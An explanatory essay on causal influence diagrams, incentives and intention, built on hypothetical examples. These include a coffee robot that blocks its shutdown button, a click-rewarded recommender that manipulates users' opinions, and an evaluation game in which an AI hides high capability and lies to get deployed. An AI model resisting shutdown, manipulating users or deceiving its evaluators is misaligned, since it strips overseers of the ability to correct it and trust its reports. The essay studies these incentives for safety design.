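# When an AI agent's world model differs from its designer's causal graph

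## Causal influence diagrams and how incentives are read from them

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for what the agent is trying to obtain, and nodes for the parts of the world that connect the two, with arrows from causes to effects. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. AI safety researchers instead assume that an agent already chooses well, and use a diagram of its situation to work out what it has reason to control. They usually worry about its shutdown button, the source of its reward, and its users' opinions.

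A designer's causal influence diagram shows the variables and causal links that the designer believes exist. A trained agent acts on the world model it has learned, which may differ from the diagram. How much this difference matters depends on what one can conclude from even a perfectly accurate diagram.

### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, every node is a variable. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, which makes X a parent of Y. A directed path is a chain of arrows pointing the same way, and no directed path may return to its starting node. The graph shows only which variables affect which. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from the *model*, which adds the values each variable can take and the probability of each value given the values of its parents. One graph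 therefore fits many models, which limits what can be proved from the graph alone.

The arrows are causal because they describe what happens under intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a sprinkler that runs half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler runs and 0.1 if it does not. Seeing healthy grass therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler is running from 0.5 to 0.9. Laying healthy turf is an intervention, so it leaves that probability at 0.5. The standard notation for an intervention, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X = x).

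A structural causal model adds detail by making each variable a deterministic function of its parents and its own random term, so all the randomness in the model comes from those terms. Intervening to set X to x means replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. $Y_x$ is the value Y takes in the altered model.

The functions matter for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened otherwise. As Carey points out, two models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler runs, and the tenth is healthy exactly when it does not. In the other, eight in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler runs, one is always healthy and one never is. Both models predict that nine lawns in ten will be healthy with the sprinkler on and one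 in ten with it off. But they disagree about whether a lawn that is healthy today would have been healthy with the sprinkler on. If the sprinkler runs half the time, the probability is 0.9 in the first model and 1 in the second. The main definition of an incentive is a counterfactual of this kind, so it needs the functions as well as the probabilities.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

To turn a causal graph into a causal influence diagram, the designer marks some nodes as decisions and some as utilities. The rest are chance variables. Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. For example, if there is no arrow from the weather to the decision, the agent decides without observing the weather.

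*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds functions and probabilities to the diagram and calls the result a structural causal influence model. Every node except the decisions gets a function. The agent chooses its decisions using a policy, π, a rule that picks a decision for each possible observation. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, so one can compute the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$, the probability-weighted average of U, where U is the total across all utility nodes. An optimal policy maximizes this expected utility.

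The definitions of incentives all refer to optimal policies. They describe what a competent agent would do without explaining how the agent works internally.

### A robot and its shutdown button

One invented example illustrates all of them. A robot is delivering coffee and gets a utility of 1 if the coffee arrives. It has a shutdown button, which somebody will press with probability 0.5. Before it knows whether anyone will press the button, the robot must choose whether to block it, which subtracts 0.1 from its utility. If somebody presses the button and the robot hasn't blocked it, the robot stops and the coffee never arrives.

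| Robot's decision | Button | Shutdown | Coffee | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | pressed | yes | no | 0 |
| leave | not pressed | no | yes | 1 |
| block | pressed | no | yes | 0.9 |
| block | not pressed | no | yes | 0.9 |

The diagram's main path is decision → shutdown → coffee → utility. Another arrow runs from the button press to shutdown, and a third runs directly from the decision to utility, representing the utility lost by blocking. No arrow points into the decision, because the robot observes nothing.

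Leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Blocking it gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the optimal policy is to block. The robot's utility function includes only coffee and the penalty for blocking, with no term for shutdown.

### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, X has it if

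$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

where $g^X$ is any new function for X that takes the same inputs as the old one. In the example, a robot with control over the button press would make sure that nobody pressed, leave the button alone, and collect 1 in place of 0.9. So the press has a value of control of 0.1.

However, the robot has no influence over whether anybody presses. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) makes the same point with a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but usually has no means to bring it about. Value of control measures what an agent would gain from controlling, so predicting its behaviour also requires considering what it can influence.

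### Response incentives

Influence also runs from the world to the decision. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision with all the random terms held fixed. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

The robot in the example observes nothing, so its decision can't respond to anything. If it can watch the button, an information link runs from the press to the decision. The best policy is then to block when somebody reaches for the button and to leave it alone otherwise, which yields 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Because this policy depends on the press, the press has a response incentive.

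*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) notes that designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the machine shuts down when asked. This robot does respond to its button, but by blocking it. The definition requires that pressing the button change the decision but doesn't specify how, so a response incentive on the button is necessary for obedience but not sufficient.

The graphical test for a response incentive on X starts by deleting the information links that an optimal agent can ignore. These come from observations that carry no further information about the utility that the decision can affect, once the agent knows its decision and everything else it observes. If no directed path from X to the decision remains, no model that fits the original graph has a response incentive on X.

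Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not affect grades. The test therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction and keeps the link from school. As a result, the predictor can have a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of its inputs, but it cannot have one on gender.

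### Instrumental control incentives

The concept that matters most for shutdown and reward combines wanting to control a variable with being able to. A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the agent can change its utility by influencing that variable through its decision. In the formal definition, X has one in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (whatever the agent observes when it chooses) if, for all optimal policies π\*,

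$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility of an optimal policy. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual. $X_d$ is the value X would have taken had the agent chosen d, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when X is set to that value but the agent's actual decision is otherwise left in place. Switching to d therefore affects utility only through X.

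The formula as printed leaves d unspecified. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues requires the two sides to differ for some alternative decision d in some context that can occur. This requirement matters in the robot example because the robot's optimal decision is to block, so setting d = block on the left changes nothing.

Take d = leave, then, and let S stand for shutdown. The robot still blocks the button, and still pays 0.1 for it, but shutdown takes the value it would have had if the robot had left the button alone. Half the time, then, somebody presses and the robot stops:

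$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{block}}[U_{S_{\text{leave}}}] = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The ordinary expected utility of blocking is 0.9. The two numbers differ, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown. The difference, 0.5, is the utility the robot gains through its effect on shutdown.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, picture this another way. They give the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the agent has this incentive with respect to X. In the example, the first copy affects shutdown and the second determines the utility lost by blocking it.

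The button press, by contrast, has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The robot's choice does not affect whether anybody presses, so forcing the press to the value it would have had under a different choice leaves the utility at 0.9. This is the result one would want from the definitions for an event the robot would benefit from preventing but cannot prevent.

Whether the robot has an incentive to control shutdown can also depend on the context. When the robot can watch the button and sees somebody about to press it, its optimal decision is to block, which gives a utility of 0.9. If it blocked but shutdown still happened as it would have if the robot had left the button alone, the robot would lose the coffee and keep the 0.1 penalty for blocking, for a utility of −0.1. This difference gives it an incentive to control shutdown. When nobody is about to press the button,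 the robot stays on under either decision, so it has no such incentive.

An instrumental control incentive on shutdown means that the agent's decision can affect its utility through shutdown, not that the agent will prevent shutdown. If the penalty for blocking is raised to 0.6, blocking yields 0.4 and leaving the button alone yields 0.5, so the robot leaves it alone. The incentive is still there by definition, because the utility would rise from 0.5 to 1 if shutdown took the value it would have had under blocking, without the penalty.

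The definition excludes side effects. If blocking the button always scratches the casing, and scratches don't affect coffee or cost, then every optimal policy scratches the casing, but the casing has no instrumental control incentive. Carey uses a separate concept, the impact incentive, for anything an optimal agent changes relative to some baseline policy, whether on purpose or not.

### The path test

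Computing nested counterfactuals requires functions and probabilities that designers seldom have. Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives* that, for a graph with a single decision, the graph alone determines whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible. It is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

One half of the proof covers graphs with no directed path from the decision through X to utility. If there is no directed path from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, and forcing it to that value changes nothing. If there is no directed path from X to utility, forcing X to any value leaves utility unchanged. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal in every model that fits the graph. The other half covers graphs that do have a directed path from the decision through X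 to utility. For these, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Choosing 1 yields a utility of 1, but forcing X to the value it would have had under 0 makes the utility 0. So for any graph with such a path, there is at least one model in which the incentive exists.

A path in the graph means only that the incentive is present for at least one set of numbers, though if there is no path, the incentive is absent for all of them. Suppose nobody ever presses the robot's button. The path through shutdown is still in the graph, but the incentive is gone because the robot won't be shut down whatever it does. The graph also doesn't show how large an incentive is. If the chance of a press is one in a hundred, the diagram is the same, but the robot leaves the button alone (0.99 against 0.9)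 and the gap in the formula is 0.01. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it.

The useful results are therefore the negative ones, which rule out an incentive, and designers use the test mainly to look for designs that produce them. The standard example is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by manipulating those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still shift the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer affect the reward. This removes the incentive to manipulate them, provided that the predictions reflect the user's original preferences and not the effect of earlier posts.

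### What the designer has to know already

A designer must know the causal structure to apply the test. Everitt and colleagues concede this in *Agent Incentives*, but reply that much of the structure follows from the designers' own choices. For example, whoever writes the reward function knows what goes into it. This reply is reasonable for the arrows into the reward, but less reassuring for the arrows between a user's opinions and clicks, which nobody designed.

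The theorems also concern one decision at a time, while real shutdown problems tend to have at least two. In Carey's general version, the machine first makes a decision that may sway whether the human asks for shutdown, and later decides whether to comply. When a single agent makes several decisions, the test can still rule out an incentive. If all the other decisions are treated as chance variables and no path runs from the remaining decision through X to utility, there is no incentive on X at that decision. The test is less reliable with several agents, because other agents may adapt to a change that the test assumes they ignore.

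The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure, because the formula compares two versions of the same occasion and no experiment can both block the robot's button and leave it alone on that occasion. The coffee robot's numbers were easy to calculate only because the example specified its functions. Carey accepts that estimating the strength of an incentive from realistic data would require extra independence assumptions or a different definition.

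Designers who agree on the facts can still draw different diagrams of the same system. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward to expect from each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If a designer treats the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so an instrumental control incentive on that state is possible. If the designer instead treats only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with that estimate as its utility, the next state no longer lies on a path from action to utility, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. The machine and its effects on the world are the same in both diagrams, but any conclusion about incentives applies only to the system as a particular diagram describes it.

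### Whose graph the robot uses

Causal influence diagrams also assume that the agent "knows" the set-up it faces, because its makers designed it for that set-up or trained it there beforehand. This assumption is easy to miss because it does not appear in the mathematics, but Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) state it in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Carey similarly distinguishes an agent's intent, which one establishes by evaluating a model of the agent's beliefs, from an instrumental control incentive, which one establishes by evaluating a model of reality.

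The coffee robot example assumed that the robot's model matched the designer's graph. The figures 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 all came from that graph, which has an arrow from decision to shutdown and another from shutdown to coffee. But the robot decides whether to block the button using its own model, which may lack one of those arrows or have no variable for shutdown at all. If the two graphs disagree, which one should we use for the path test?

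## Diagrams of the world and diagrams of an agent's beliefs

Which diagram to use depends on what one wants to predict. The robot uses its own model to choose its actions, so that model determines whether it blocks the button. Whether the coffee then arrives depends on how the button really works. To predict both, one finds the policy that is optimal in the robot's model, then uses an accurate diagram of the world to work out the results of that policy.

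Suppose the button works as before, but the robot believes that somebody has disconnected it. In its model, leaving the button alone yields a utility of 1 and blocking it yields 0.9, so the robot leaves it alone. It actually averages 0.5, because half the time somebody presses the button and the robot stops. Now suppose instead that the button is dead, but the robot believes that it works. The robot blocks it and gets 0.9, although leaving it alone would have yielded 1. A designer who calculated from the true diagram alone would get both cases wrong, predicting that the robot blocks the working button and ignores the dead one.

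### Two readings of one diagram

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe two uses of structural causal influence models in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A model can represent the world as an agent believes it to be, which is the standard reading for questions about intention because what an agent intends depends on its beliefs and desires. A model can also represent the world as it is, which is more useful for inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

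The notation doesn't show whether a diagram represents the world or an agent's beliefs. The path test is a theorem about graphs, so it holds in both cases. It shows whether an agent that knew the facts could have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown if the graph is an accurate one of the world, but if the graph is a subjective influence diagram, it shows whether an agent with those beliefs could regard shutdown as worth controlling.

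| Question | Diagram needed |
|---|---|
| What will the agent choose? | its beliefs |
| What is it trying to bring about? | its beliefs |
| What will its choice lead to? | the world |
| What would a correctly informed agent have reason to control? | the world |
| How much does a mistaken belief cost the agent? | both |

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues noted as a limitation of their method that incentives often depend on an agent's beliefs as much as on reality.

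Later work on causal diagrams allowed for one narrow kind of ignorance. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that agents know about when they choose their policies from interventions that come afterwards. If engineers disconnect the robot's button and the robot learns of it in time, it works out a new policy and leaves the button alone. If they do it secretly, the robot keeps blocking the button. This distinction covers an agent whose model was right until somebody changed the world, but not one whose model was wrong from the start. The paper lists detailed subjective beliefs as future work.

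### Networks of influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues suggested extending their analysis to an existing language for drawing beliefs explicitly. Gal and Pfeffer, who had been developing the language since 2003, describe it in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2008). Each node of the network, which they call a block, is a complete influence diagram, usually with several agents in it. The top-level block typically represents reality, and the other blocks represent mental models that somebody might be using.

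Special chance nodes connect the blocks. Bob's node for one of Alice's decisions gives the probability he assigns to her making it by reasoning within a particular block. That block can contain nodes of the same kind, so Bob's model of Alice can include Alice's model of Bob. The connections can also form a loop, which represents "Bob thinks that Alice thinks that Bob thinks" and so on in a finite diagram.

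One of their examples comes from baseball. Alice manages the batting team and can tell a runner to steal a base, which means running for the next base while the pitcher throws. Bob manages the pitching team and can call a pitch-out, a throw that makes it easier to get a stealing runner out but puts his team at a disadvantage if nobody runs. They decide at the same time. A slow runner who steals is out 80% of the time against a pitch-out and 60% otherwise. For a fast runner, the figures are 40% and 20%.

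Both managers know the runner is slow, but Bob thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Alice believes the runner is fast. The network represents this with two blocks that differ only in the runner's speed. Alice does better by stealing in the fast-runner block, no matter what Bob does, and by staying put in the slow-runner block. Bob therefore expects a steal with probability 0.8.

In Gal and Pfeffer's example, when Alice's team is ahead and she steals, Bob gains 26 on average with a pitch-out and 4 without one. If she doesn't steal, he loses 10 with a pitch-out. Bob puts the probability of a steal at 0.8, so his expected payoff is 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 if he calls a pitch-out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 if he doesn't. (Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not call the pitch-out, but the payoffs in their own table favour it.) Alice knows that the runner is slow and doesn't send him, so Bob loses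 10 by calling the pitch-out. His only mistake was about what Alice believed, since he was right about the runner and the rules of the game.

These networks also separate an agent's best response, the best policy given its beliefs, from the strategy it actually plays. Suppose Bob knows that at the second pitch he has a 0.3 probability of giving in to pressure from experts and calling a pitch-out, whatever he thinks best by then. His best response may be never to call one, but he will actually call one at least 30% of the time, and he can allow for this when deciding on the first pitch. The distinction is useful because every definition of an incentive in the previous section assumed an optimal policy. An agent can depart from a designer's prediction because it has false beliefs or because it fails to act on true ones, and each cause requires a different correction to the diagram.

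Gal and Pfeffer show how to convert any such network into a single multi-agent diagram. The conversion preserves the calculations but no longer separates reality from mental models, because it represents both as ordinary variables. They also built a network that modelled its opponents' reasoning, and it beat the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition without advance information about their strategies.

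### What it means to intend an outcome

A network of influence diagrams predicts what agents will do but doesn't define what they are trying to achieve, which is what designers want to know when they ask whether a machine is *trying* to avoid shutdown. Ward and colleagues define what an agent with a single decision is trying to achieve, using a model of the agent's beliefs.

Their idea starts from an everyday test of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good once it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want to start it even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend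 to destroy the car.

In the formal version, a setting is one complete assignment of values to all the random terms in the model. The coffee robot example has two settings, one where somebody presses the button and one where nobody does. Suppose an agent follows policy π but could have followed any policy in a reference set instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in a setting **e** if three conditions hold.

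1. There is a set of variables **Y** that includes **O**, and each variable in **Y** comes with a set of settings. For the variables in **O**, those settings include **e**.
2. Some policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the reference set satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}],$$

where $W$ is the collection of those sets of settings.

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

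The left-hand side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, π. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if each variable in **Y** took, in its listed settings, the value it would have under π. In other settings, the variable responds to the alternative policy as usual.

The original robot, with a true model and a penalty of 0.1, expects 0.9 from blocking the button and 0.5 from leaving it alone. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on whenever somebody pressed the button, as it would be after blocking it, leaving the button alone would yield 1. The inequality therefore holds with the guarantee, since 0.9 ≤ 1, but fails without it, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5. So the robot intentionally stays on when somebody presses the button. When nobody presses it, the robot would stay on anyway, so a guarantee for that setting adds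 nothing. The third condition therefore excludes that setting, and the robot does not intentionally stay on there.

Replacing shutdown with coffee in this calculation gives the same result. The robot intends the coffee and intends to stay on as a means to it, as a definition meant to capture instrumental goals should imply.

The first condition allows **Y** to be larger than **O** because agents often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her the deduction alone would not make keeping the money as good as giving it, but guaranteeing all three benefits would. She therefore intends each benefit as part of a larger set. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but the third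 condition excludes this outcome because the other three are enough without it.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending the outcome. With a penalty of 0.6 for blocking, the robot leaves the button alone and still has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown, but it doesn't intend to be shut down. If the same shutdowns were guaranteed even when the robot blocked the button, blocking would be worse, since the robot would incur the penalty and still lose the coffee. According to Ward and colleagues, intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns whether an optimal agent would gain or lose from its influence on a variable.

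All these expectations come from the agent's model, so its mistakes carry over into its intentions. A robot that blocks a dead button intends to prevent a shutdown that could not have happened. Ward and colleagues consider this a strength of the definition, because whether an agent intended something should not depend on whether it succeeded.

### Louis and his uncle

A case philosophers have discussed at length best shows why the agent's own diagram matters. Louis sets out for his uncle's house to kill him. On the way he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

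In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people. His plan gives him a path from his decision through his uncle's death to his utility, but no path runs from the pedestrian's death to his utility. If he were certain that the pedestrian would die whatever he did, he would have just as much reason to go on to his uncle's house. So although he planned to kill his uncle, he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues add that he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian either.

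An accurate diagram contains one death, while Louis's contains two. In the accurate diagram, a path runs from Louis's driving through the pedestrian's death to his utility, so an instrumental control incentive is possible. This correctly describes what Louis would have had reason to do if he had recognized the pedestrian, but it is the wrong explanation of why the car hit him. An investigator who had only the accurate diagram would see that Louis had a motive and a means, and would mistake the accident for murder.

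Establishing that Louis caused his uncle's death still requires the accurate diagram, because Louis's own diagram has no arrow for it. Responsibility for harm usually depends on both what someone caused and what they intended, so assessing Louis's responsibility requires the accurate diagram for causation and his own for intention.

### Causes in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" is a technical term from the work of computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A decision is an actual cause of an outcome in a setting if both occur there and a different decision would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so if dropping a match causes a forest fire, "dropping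 a match and sneezing" is not an actual cause because the sneeze is unnecessary.

The proof relies on the third condition in the definition of intention, that no setting can be removed from the list without breaking the inequality. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome as the agent's own in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and the inequality would still hold without that setting. The alternative policy would therefore have led to a different outcome in every setting on the list.

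An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot affect. An earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacks this property. Ward and colleagues show the problem with a recommender system that is rewarded when users watch. Its reward is highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome. Under the newer definition, it intends the user to watch when its own recommendations keep the user watching, but not when the user is asleep.

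The theorem also connects intention to the path test. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of a variable X, its model must contain a directed path from its decision through X to a utility node. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend an outcome of X. These graphical conditions are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive.

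Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own causal graph. If someone has disconnected the robot's shutdown button, an accurate diagram has no path from the robot's decision to its shutdown, and the test applied to that diagram correctly rules out an instrumental control incentive. But a robot that believes the button works still blocks it, intending to prevent shutdown. To rule out that intention, a designer has to know that the path is also missing from the robot's model.

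Designers seldom know what causal model an agent believes. Ward and colleagues accept that the subjective causal models of real AI systems are hard to examine, and propose a behavioural test of intention that matches the subjective definition under strong assumptions. They also assume that one can understand a system as using a causal model of its environment nearly optimally, but say it is unclear how far that is true of language models.

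### Several agents with different diagrams

Louis was mistaken about a fact, but an agent can also be mistaken about another agent, as Bob was about Alice. Mistakes about other agents are likely to matter whenever people test or supervise a machine that has some idea of what they are doing.

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Game theorists usually assume that all the agents know the diagram, know that the others know it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its framework contains a list of subjective MAIDs, one of which is marked as true. Each subjective MAID consists of an ordinary MAID with its probabilities and the probability each agent assigns to every subjective MAID on the list.

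Because the items refer to one another, a short list can hold beliefs about beliefs to unlimited depth. The probabilities assigned to the AI in the true item represent what it believes. If they refer to another item, that item shows what the AI thinks the human believes, and so on. This chain is called a belief hierarchy.

Foxabbott and colleagues impose one restriction on the list, the coherence condition. Write **S** for the list and $P_i^S$ for agent i's beliefs in item S. The condition is

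$$P_i^S(\{S' \in \mathbf{S} : P_i^{S'} = P_i^S\}) = 1.$$

An agent assigns zero probability to any item in which its own beliefs differ from those it actually has. It may be wrong about the world and about other agents, but not about its own beliefs.

Foxabbott and colleagues add in a footnote that one can also read the "true" diagram as the subjective beliefs of whoever is modelling the situation. The same is true of any designer's graph, because calling it objective assumes that the designer got it right.

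### An honesty test that looks like a capability test

Their running example is an evaluation. An AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9. It knows which, and reports "high" or "low" to a human, who then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing whether the AI is honest, but the AI believes the human is testing whether it is dangerously capable.

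| | The true game, as the human sees it | The game the AI believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| The human observes | capability and report | report only |
| Human's payoff of 1 | deploying an honest AI | deploying an AI with low capability |
| Human's payoff of −5 | deploying a dishonest AI | deploying an AI with high capability |
| Human's payoff of 0 | not deploying | not deploying |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

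In the true game, the human does best by deploying the AI exactly when its report is true, and the AI's best response is to tell the truth. Both then receive 1 every time. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

In the game the AI believes it is playing, one Nash equilibrium has the AI always reporting "low" and the human deploying it whenever it does. The human knows that one such AI in ten is dangerous, but deploying still has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is greater than 0. The AI expects a payoff of 1.

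The AI and the human each act on their own diagram, so the AI always reports "low" and the human deploys it only if the report is true. Nine times in ten, the AI's capability is low and the human deploys it. One time in ten, the AI hides a high capability, and the human sees the lie and doesn't deploy it. The AI's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the human's is 0.9.

This pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game. In the true game, the AI could raise its payoff to 1 by being honest. In the game the AI believes in, the human can't follow the policy of deploying only on true reports, because the human does not see the AI's capability. An evaluator who solved the true game would predict honesty, but the AI lies because it misunderstands what the test rewards. Foxabbott and colleagues invented this game, so we would have to measure how often trained systems misjudge a test this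 way.

The usual treatment of differing beliefs can't represent the example. Since the work of the economist John Harsanyi in the 1960s, game theorists have mostly assumed a common prior: everyone starts with the same probabilities, and their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Formally, there must be probabilities p over the list such that, for every agent i and every item S′,

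$$p(S') = \sum_{S \in \mathbf{S}} P_i^S(S')\,p(S).$$

The evaluation game has two items, the true one and the one the AI believes in. The AI is always certain of its own item, so its equation sets p(true item) = 0. The human is certain of the true item, but no observation can raise the AI's probability from 0 to 1.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that Gal and Pfeffer's networks also rely on a common prior. But Gal and Pfeffer present the managers' conflicting beliefs about the runner as a case that relaxes this assumption, so the two frameworks may be closer than Foxabbott and colleagues suggest.

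### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a game with such beliefs always has a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best available according to its own beliefs. But they argue that Nash equilibrium is unsuitable for these games because it puts too few limits on what one agent can expect of another.

A policy in their framework has to specify what an agent would do in every situation on the list, including those the agent considers impossible. The human is certain that the true game is the one being played, so the human expects to lose nothing by acting at random in the game the AI believes in. A policy of acting at random there and deploying only on true reports in the true game is therefore a best response for the human.

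The AI, however, thinks it is in the other game, so it expects random deployment. If deployment is random, the AI's report makes no difference, and always reporting "low" is as good as any other policy. The two policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the human's policy also forms an equilibrium with an honest AI or with one that always reports "high", so the equilibrium concept doesn't rule out any report.

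However, the AI has no reason to expect random behaviour. It believes that the human shares its view of the game, and in that game a rational human facing an AI that always reports "low" would always deploy. Deploying would give the human a payoff of 0.4, while tossing a coin would give only half that. Nash equilibrium requires each agent to respond well to the others' policies, but not to regard the others as rational given what it thinks they believe.

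### Reasoning to a finite depth

Foxabbott and colleagues propose instead to cut the hierarchy off at a finite depth and solve it from the bottom up. At the lowest level, one agent faces a diagram in which everyone else's policy is fixed, so it has an ordinary decision problem with a best answer. That answer replaces the agent's beliefs one level up, so the next agent also faces an ordinary decision problem. This repeats until every agent in the true diagram has a policy.

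The evaluation game uses a hierarchy of depth three and starts from the assumption that the AI believes the human expects honest reports.

1. In the game the AI believes in, a human who expects honesty deploys on a report of "low" (payoff 1) and refuses on a report of "high" (payoff −5 for deploying).
2. An AI that expects this always reports "low" and expects the human to deploy it every time.
3. The real human foresees this, sees the AI's true capability, and deploys it only when "low" is true.

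As one would have expected from the start, the AI hides a high capability and fails the test when it does. Each agent's policy is now a best response to what that agent believes about the other, so neither agent has to expect random behaviour.

The method needs a starting assumption, which can affect the result. Suppose the AI thought the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth. By the same steps, the imagined human would deploy on a report of "high", the AI would always report "high", and the real human would deploy it only one time in ten. Honest reporting is a natural default, but it is an assumption about how the AI pictures the human, so the evaluator would have to check it. The method also requires agents to be open-minded, meaning that for any situation an agent can meet, it must give some probability to a diagram in which that situation could arise. An agent that met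 a situation none of its diagrams allowed for would have no policy for it.

The two diagrams of the evaluation game differ on what the human can see and wants, but both include the AI's capability, its report and the decision to deploy. The model inside a trained system might not have a separate variable for any of these.

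## When the agent has no separate variable for the shutdown button or the reward channel

A robot may block the shutdown button even if its model contains nothing that corresponds to shutdown. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the robot can't intend to prevent shutdown, because an agent can only intend outcomes of variables in its own model. What it does depends on what its model has in place of the missing variable.

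A model can differ from the designer's graph by lacking an arrow, or by having the right arrows but the wrong probabilities. It can also lack a variable, merge two variables into one, or split one into two, as Louis's model does with his uncle and the pedestrian. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, work through an example with several of these faults at once. A farming agent models how grain, fertiliser, soil and rain affect its barley, but its model has no variable for fungus, no action for applying fungicide, and no arrow from the choice of grain to the size of the crop. One year much of the harvest is deformed. Planting more barley is unlikely to give the agent the concept of a fungus, so a neighbour has to explain it.

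Innes and colleagues assume that the agent's model lacks some variables, but that every variable it has also appears in the true model. The agent can then repair its model by adding the missing variables and correcting the arrows. A merged variable violates this assumption, so the agent also has to split that variable into separate ones.

### Three false models of one button

The coffee robot shows how much the type of mismatch matters. As before, somebody presses the button half the time, coffee is worth 1, and blocking the button subtracts 0.1.

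| What the robot's model contains | Expected utility of leaving | Expected utility of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true structure | 0.5 | 0.9 | block |
| shutdown, but no effect of blocking on it | 0.5 | 0.4 | leave |
| a button that nobody ever presses | 1.0 | 0.9 | leave |
| no shutdown, but an effect of blocking on coffee | 0.5 | 0.9 | block |

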